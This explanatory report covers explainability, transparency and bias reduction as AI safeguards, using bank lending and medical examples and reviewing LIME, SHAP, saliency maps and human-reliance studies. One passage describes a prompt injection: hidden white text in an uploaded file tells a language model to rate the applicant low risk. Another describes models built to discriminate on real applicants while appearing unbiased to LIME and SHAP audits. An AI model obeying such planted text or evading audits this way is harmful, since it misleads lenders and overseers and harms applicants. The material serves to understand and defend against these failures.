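# Explainability, transparency and bias reduction as AI safety mechanisms, and their limits for large language models

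## What are explainability, transparency and bias reduction meant to protect against?

Explainability, transparency and bias reduction are safeguards that organisations apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that influence decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Explainability means giving the reasons for a particular output. Transparency means letting people find out how a developer built and tested a system. Bias reduction means reducing differences in how a system treats groups of people. All three became standard when most AI systems did a single job, but companies and regulators now also apply them to large language models, which can do many different jobs.

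### One bank, two models

A bank that lends to households might run two AI models. The first produces a credit score for each applicant, which here is the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. It uses five inputs (income, existing debt, years of credit history, late payments in the last two years, and the share of available credit in use). Applicants who score below a cut-off get the loan. This model is task-specific, meaning its developer built it for one job with a fixed kind of output. After a few years the bank knows which borrowers repaid, so it can check the model against ground truth (the correct answer or real outcome), though it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

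The second is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that produces text one piece, or token, at a time. The bank rents it from an outside company. The model processes applicants' documents, such as payslips or a letter explaining a gap in employment, summarises each file for a loan officer, and drafts the bank's letters to customers. It is a general-purpose model, because its developer did not choose lending as its task and it could also translate a novel or write software. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose systems from others by how many values can vary independently in the output. A credit score has one such value, while the number in a letter cannot be fixed in advance.

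The bank is the deployer of both models, meaning the organisation that puts them to use, but it is the developer of only the scoring model. How much it can learn about the language model depends largely on what that model's developer, another company, chooses to disclose.

### What the words mean

Authorities define "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human (why the model produced it) and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings (how it got there). The US standards agency NIST nearly reverses these definitions. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF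 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, explainability covers the "how", while interpretability covers the "why" and what the output means to the user.

If the bank tells a refused applicant "you had two late payments", it has given her an explanation in the Financial Stability Institute's vocabulary, but something closer to an interpretation in NIST's. A supplier that promises the bank an "interpretable" model could be using either definition.

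Here, explainability means how well a person can be told why a model gave a particular output, and interpretability means how well a person can understand the inner workings that produced it. These definitions follow Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who add that an interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable. If the credit score is a simple points table, a loan officer can add up the points by hand and see both how the score was calculated and the reason for it. With a more complex model, the bank may be able to give a reason even though no one understands how the model works. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

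Transparency here means disclosing facts about a system (its data, design, tests, limits and use) to users, regulators or the public. Some authorities use the word more widely, such as the Alan Turing Institute, whose *Transparency and Explainability* includes the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did. Separating transparency from explainability is useful because a bank can provide one without the other. It could publish the full design of its scoring model without refused applicants understanding why they were turned down, or give every applicant a reason while keeping the design secret.

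Bias here means a systematic difference between groups of people in a model's outputs or errors, which may or may not be unfair. The groups of most concern usually share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which law or ethics restricts different treatment. NIST uses "bias" more broadly, to include institutional habits and misjudgements by people who read a model's output. It notes that bias can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

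Policy documents tend to list explainability, transparency and bias reduction among the requirements for "trustworthy AI". NIST gives a trustworthy system seven characteristics: it produces valid and reliable results, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and faults, is transparent and accountable, can be explained and interpreted, protects privacy, and treats people fairly, with harmful bias under control. The three safeguards belong to three of these. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, and warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. Patro and colleagues list eight principles of "responsible AI" that cover much the same ground, but they include truthfulness, which NIST does not list separately.

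### How each safeguard is supposed to work

An explanation, a document or a statistic prevents harm only when somebody acts on it, so the safety argument for each mechanism is a chain of steps.

Explainability can help correct a wrong refusal. The scoring model rates an applicant as too risky, and the bank's explanation attributes the refusal to two late payments. That explanation must be faithful, meaning that the late payments actually drove the score and aren't just a plausible reason for refusal. Someone must then notice that the reason is wrong. Here the applicant knows that she has never paid late, and a credit bureau has merged her file with that of someone with the same name. She needs a way to object, and the bank has to correct the record and score her again. An engineer can similarly correct the model as a whole by noticing across many explanations that it relies on an accidental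 pattern in the data, and then retraining it.

Explanation methods seem to have been more useful to engineers than to end users. Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used these methods. Most deployments were internal, with engineers using the methods for sanity checks and to find spurious correlations. The organisations struggled to offer explanations to end users, partly because of privacy risks. Newman also shows that different groups want different things from an explanation. Engineers want to control and improve the system, the people working with it want to know when they can rely on it, and policymakers want protection against bias and some agency for the individual. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can easily fail another.

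Noticing a problem does not guarantee that anyone will correct it, either. Newman's example is *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, which ended in 2017. The courts did not regard a criminal risk-assessment algorithm's lack of explainability, or its potential racial bias, as a violation of due process.

Transparency protects people only if someone understands what has been disclosed and can act on it. Suppose the developer of the language model gives the bank a document saying that it tested the model almost entirely on English text. Someone at the bank has to understand what this implies for applicants who write in Polish, and have the authority to keep those applications away from the model until the bank has run its own tests. The disclosure doesn't help these applicants if the document gets no further than the purchasing department, or if the compliance officer who understands it cannot delay the launch.

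Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Supervisors differ on how firms should treat such models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Japan's financial regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model on the best information available.

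Bias reduction begins with measurement. Suppose the scoring model rejects 30% of applicants born abroad and 15% of those born in the country. The bank can discover this only if it knows who belongs to which group, which it may never have recorded, and it has to decide which statistic to compare. Next it must find the cause of the gap. If the cause is the credit-history input, because newcomers have short histories even when they pay reliably, the bank could add rent payments as further evidence. If the cause is a difference in income, the bank did not create it, and people will disagree about whether the bank should offset it. The bank has to measure again after any change, since a fix for one group can raise the error rate for another. Changing the model also won't remove disparities that arise outside it, such as when a loan officer overrides the score more readily for some applicants than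 for others.

Any of these chains can fail at any step. If a chain had five steps and each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The figures are illustrative and real steps are not independent, but the calculation is a reason to be cautious about evidence on a single step. A method may produce faithful explanations without preventing any wrongful refusals.

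### Where the safeguards came from

Bank supervisors wanted something like explainability well before the current debate about AI. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a guide to examining credit-scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents that US regulators rescinded in 2026. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, objected to internal rating models that were a "black box" to the bank's own staff. US regulators issued general guidance in 2011 on model risk, the danger of loss from models that are wrong or misused.

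Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that many guidelines of this kind never mention explainability by name. Instead, the guidelines imply it through the duties they impose. Directors should understand the models well enough to challenge them, developers should document their assumptions and logic, and independent validators should check that the design is sound.

Those rules mainly protected the bank. Data protection law extended protection to the people affected by a decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is a standard example.

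Research developed alongside the law. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has made explainable AI a major focus since 2016. Over the same decade, computer scientists began to treat discrimination as something engineers could measure and constrain, often using lending, hiring and criminal risk scores as test cases. Patro and colleagues write that work on responsible AI for task-specific systems has produced significant breakthroughs, some with mathematical guarantees. Statements of principle then brought explainability, transparency and bias reduction together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued its AI principles in 2019. An expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI the same year, and NIST's framework followed in 2023.

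In the United States, different documents now cover the bank's two models. On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers the scoring model but not the language model, and it sets no enforceable standard even for the scoring model.

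In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its bank examiners that mostly covers generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "super intelligence", a term federal agencies began using for AI in general after an executive order that autumn. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors a bank could weigh when it rates the risk of a use of AI, along with the customer impact and whether the bank can reverse the decision.

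NIST is also revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to a notice on the web edition, the White House tasked the agency in July 2025 with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment in December 2026.

### Harms they were never aimed at

The people who developed these safeguards mostly had in mind decisions about individuals, where someone can examine the reason for a decision and compare outcomes across groups. Much of what can go wrong with the bank's language model does not involve such a decision. For example, the model might draft a letter offering a customer a three-month repayment holiday when the bank has no such scheme. Researchers call invented facts like this hallucinations. Explaining how the model produced the offer would come too late for a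 customer who had already stopped paying. Publishing a description of the training data would not correct the letter, and bias reduction might not address the error because it might affect every group equally.

Preventing misuse is even further from the purpose of these mechanisms. An applicant could upload a document containing an instruction, hidden in white text on a white page, that tells the model to describe the file as low risk. Patro and colleagues discuss this technique, known as prompt injection, along with the leakage of personal data that a model has memorised from its training text. NIST covers such problems mainly under safety, security and privacy, and its remedies for safety include rigorous testing, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

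The three safeguards were not meant to ensure accuracy either, even for the scoring model. The bank could explain every score, publish the design and equalise refusal rates across groups, and still lend to people who cannot repay. The safeguards can indirectly help prevent errors. For example, a developer that discloses how often its model invents facts gives the bank a reason to have someone check each letter before it goes out.

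## How is a task-specific model explained, and is the explanation correct?

When a credit-scoring model is too complicated to read like a points table, a bank can use a separate method to work out afterwards why an applicant got a certain score. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. It can misdescribe how the model produced the score, even when the model has assessed the applicant correctly.

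### Models that people can read

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether an applicant has paid late in the last two years and, if so, whether her debt is more than 40% of her income. Anyone who follows the branches learns both the decision and the reason for it. This works only for small trees. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that common tree-building algorithms might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate.

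A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve that the algorithm fits to the data. In a hospital model, f₁ might plot risk against age, staying flat until 50 and then climbing. A doctor can inspect each curve separately, because its shape doesn't depend on the other inputs.

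### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that is easier to interpret. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

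The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a model relying on this pattern would have rated asthmatics as low-risk and recommended treating them at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

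If the rules contained this pattern, the neural networks almost certainly did too. The team knew how to fix that, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried about other patterns nobody had spotted. Perhaps hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. No one could read the networks to check. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing a single weight.

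Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a GAM that also included a few curves for pairs of inputs. The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 inputs for each. A patient with every curve at zero scores about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds a point or more. A patient with both would score about −0.85, which is a 30% risk, if every other curve stayed at zero.

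The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, but an expert could repair the model by redrawing the asthma graph or setting it to zero. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. No one on the 1990s project had noticed either pattern. According to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the original neural network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

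To find the problem, someone had to read the model and also know how hospitals treat asthma. Test data would not have exposed it. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma pattern made the model look more accurate. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the model was good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict what will happen under the usual care, but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

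### Should important decisions use only readable models?

The pneumonia team gave up some accuracy to get a model it could read. Rudin argues that this is usually unnecessary when the data consist of meaningful inputs, such as age or number of late payments. The 2015 results support this. On the pneumonia data, the GAM with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than two complex methods (0.849 and 0.846). On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it matched the best complex method at 0.78. But that second model had 4,456 terms, far too many to read, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to that patient's risk.

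Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule model with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The length of the COMPAS form also makes data-entry errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). However, the example is a better argument against secrecy than against complexity, because Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it.

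Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations in principle. An explanation simpler than the model must sometimes disagree with it, or the bank could use the explanation instead. If the two agree for 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them. Even an explanation that always agreed with the model could be unfaithful, because it could reach the same predictions from different features. For example, if a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never used race.

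Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. But sometimes no such model exists. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, write that the most accurate models in health care, including those that analyze scans, are opaque deep-learning systems. In finance, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and the bank adds safeguards.

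Rudin concedes that readable models can take more effort and expertise to build. She also concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though researchers can design some of it into image models. Much of the disagreement could be settled case by case. A weaker version of Rudin's proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A bank should expect a readable model to do about as well as a black box on a credit score with five inputs, but there is less reason to expect this for an X-ray.

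### Explaining one output from the outside

The best-known post-hoc methods need no access to a model's inner workings. They send it altered inputs and observe how the output changes.

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME. Suppose that the bank's scoring model is a large neural network, and it rejects an applicant. LIME creates thousands of altered copies of her application, with a different income here and a different debt there, and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Then it fits a simple linear model g, restricted to a few inputs, by making this sum as small as possible:

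Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the network's output for an altered copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They might show that, for applicants like this one, debt lowers the score a lot and length of credit history hardly matters. The explanation holds only near this applicant, much as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network's output curves sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

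*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed **SHAP**, which explains the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. SHAP divides the gap among the inputs using Shapley values, which game theorists devised to share out a group's earnings according to each member's contribution. Explanations that give each input a share of the credit are called feature attributions.

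Suppose a simplified model uses only income and debt to produce a probability of approval. The average probability over all applicants is 0.20. For one applicant, it is 0.35 if only her income is known, 0.30 if only her debt is known, and 0.65 if both are known. The share of the rise from 0.20 to 0.65 attributed to income depends on which input comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
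|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Income receives 0.25 and debt 0.20, which together make up the whole rise of 0.45. The general formula for the share of input i, when there are n inputs, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs it is always ½, which gives the averages in the table. The number of combinations of inputs doubles with each extra input, from 32 for five inputs to more than a billion for thirty, so software usually estimates the values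 from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output among its inputs that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) formally proves that the solution is unique.

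The conditions do not define what it means for an input to be "unknown". A common shortcut is to replace unknown inputs with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent of one another. The method may then run the model on a made-up applicant with an income of £15,000 and debts of £400,000, and the result will affect the explanation given for an ordinary applicant.

**Counterfactual explanations.** *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and told that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. The bank finds this counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that produces a different output. Several changes often would, and the smallest is not always the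 most useful, because it may be to something the applicant can't control, such as her age, when she could reduce her debt instead. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people a varied set of counterfactuals.

A counterfactual is much easier to verify than a feature attribution, because the bank can enter the new income and see whether the model approves the loan. But it assumes that the applicant's other details and the model stay the same. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may also take on a bigger mortgage, and the bank may change its model before she applies again.

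### Do the explanations match the model?

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of the learned weights remained. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a model has learned should change considerably in both tests.

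The two methods that passed were GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. But guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps after the researchers had randomised the weights. Their maps also closely resembled those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible through many layers of randomisation, although the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the sign of each value was included. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have thought that they still explained the model's output.

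*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the paper's tests, which included images of several objects where only one determined the label. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on other tasks. Passing isn't strong evidence that a method is correct, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

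Another way to look for errors is to compare explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled an explanation in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted towards granting it. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, using measures such as the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations had in common, and found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

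In some of these disagreements, each explanation describes the model correctly. Suppose the probability of approval rises with income up to £40,000 and is flat after that. For an applicant who earns £60,000, LIME could give income no weight, because small changes in her income make no difference. SHAP would give income a positive share, because she earns more than the average applicant. A loan officer who sees only the two bar charts has no way to know that they measure different things. As a partial remedy, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could reduce the loan officer's confusion, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

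Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even an accurately computed attribution may be useless for the questions people most want to ask. Suppose approval depends on income alone. SHAP's attribution for income is then the applicant's probability of approval minus the average, say 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. The 0.45 doesn't show whether another £1,000 of income would help her, because it depends only on her current probability and the overall average, not on her probability at a slightly higher income.

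The theorem covers every method that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, has two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and if the model is a sum of separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's effect. No rule for reading these attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output responds to that input at all. The proof assumes that the model could be fairly complex, as most neural networks are. For a linear model, the attributions are informative.

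A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and checked whether attributions predicted what happened to a network's output when they varied an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were no better than chance on images.

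Their alternative is to define the question precisely and then query the model many times. If the model has ten inputs and its output can't change too suddenly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in an input matters, without any false alarms. A bank that runs its own scoring model can easily make that many queries.

All of these tests assume that the developer is honest. LIME and SHAP examine a model through artificial cases, which often don't resemble real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but makes unbiased decisions on the artificial cases. In one experiment, on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, they disguised a model that decided purely by sex. LIME then ranked a harmless input,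 loan payments relative to income, as the most important in 91% of test cases. SHAP was also fooled in 85% of cases. Researchers were still looking for defences in 2025 (*SHLIME*, 2025).

An auditor should therefore not accept explanations that show no bias as proof that a model is fair. In this experiment, a much cruder check, comparing approval rates for men and women among real applicants, would have exposed the discrimination.

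Regulators know about these weaknesses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the limitations of current methods. They also describe 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which an insurer could allow a complex model only if it is used with tools such as LIME or Shapley values. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, the insurer could consider a simpler model. Barbosa and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still count limited fidelity and the risk of misleading interpretations among the main problems with these methods in health care.

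### A shortcut in X-rays

Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned to use the word "portable" in some of the images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, and hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. It is therefore a clue to how sick a patient is likely to be, but not a sign of disease in the image. A model that relies on it can look accurate in testing and then do worse at a hospital with different equipment.

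Rudin criticises post-hoc explanations but thinks one would have revealed this problem. A saliency map that highlights a printed word is suspicious even to someone with no medical training. Other shortcuts would be harder to see. If a scanner gives the lungs a slightly different contrast, a map may highlight the lungs whether the model has detected pneumonia or recognised the scanner. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. In another of Rudin's examples, the maps explaining why a photo might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute are practically identical.

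### Finding faults and giving reasons

Explanations are most dependable when people treat them as leads to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. On web pages collected elsewhere, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%. A version trained on cleaner data did worse on the original test (89%) but better on the web pages (69%), so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the wrong version.

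LIME's developers also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photos in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was a small study, and the planted fault was easy to recognise once an explanation pointed to it. The study did not test whether explanations also help doctors or loan officers catch mistakes in individual cases.

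Developers can benefit from explanations that are sometimes wrong, because they can check each one by removing the suspicious input, retraining the model and testing it on new data. A wrong explanation wastes some of their time. A refused applicant is less able to check an explanation, since she usually gets only one and cannot run the model herself.

The bank can give her reasons that it has already checked. It can copy them from the points table or curves if the model is readable, or use a counterfactual if the model is complex. Wachter and colleagues, who argue that EU data protection law contains no binding right to an explanation, want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. For example, a credit bureau had merged one applicant's file with someone else's. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved without the two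 late payments, she knows which record to dispute. Before sending the letter, the bank can confirm this statement by deleting those payments from her application and running the model again.

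## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

A loan officer who receives a credit score with an explanation still has to decide whether to follow the score. Even a faithful explanation helps only if the officer overrides the model when it is wrong but not in the many cases where it is right. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people do this, and the results are mostly disappointing.

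### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Experimenters measure both by giving people a series of cases with known answers, deliberately including some that the model gets wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calculates over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions that people accept. If the model is wrong in ten cases and a participant follows it in eight of them, over-reliance is 80%.

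A participant's overall accuracy can hide this. For yes/no decisions:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of the advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that people accept, and b is the over-reliance rate. Suppose p is 0.8, a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, so people are right 66% of the time. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive might raise both a and b by 0.1. Accuracy then rises to 72%, even though people catch fewer of the model's mistakes. If the model had been right only half the time, the same explanation would have left accuracy unchanged at 60%.

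A reported gain in accuracy therefore may not show that explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but its participants received only correct advice, so the study didn't test whether explanations would help them reject a wrong diagnosis.

### Clinicians with a biased model

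The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such review works in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of real patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

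The clinicians diagnosed two patients on their own, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six more patients along with a model's predictions. For three patients the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

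| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful effect is possible, though even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the whole loss.

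The heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as the low bone density of older patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the model was using the bones, realise that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the prediction of pneumonia was worthless. Some clinicians who saw one still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

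Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

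### Seeing inside a readable model

Heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, but some models are simple enough for people to read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better with such a model in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw its formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom and each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions.

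People who saw a formula with just two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

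This was probably because the formula distracted them from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note to some participants' screens pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

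This is consistent with the asthma case, in which researchers found a dangerous pattern by reading a model. They were looking for faults in the model as a whole and knew how hospitals treat asthma, whereas the people pricing apartments were not experts and judged one case after another. A bank might therefore benefit from a readable scoring model because its validators can inspect it, even if showing the formula to loan officers makes no difference.

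### Do people and AI do better together?

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, accuracy at identifying fake hotel reviews was 51% for people alone, 87% for the model alone, and 75% for the two together. Explanations brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but the model was still more accurate on its own.

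Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words, were right 88% of the time.

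Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy over showing the model's confidence on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's preferred answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Explanations by human experts did no better overall. For book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, which may have taught them to be wary of the model.

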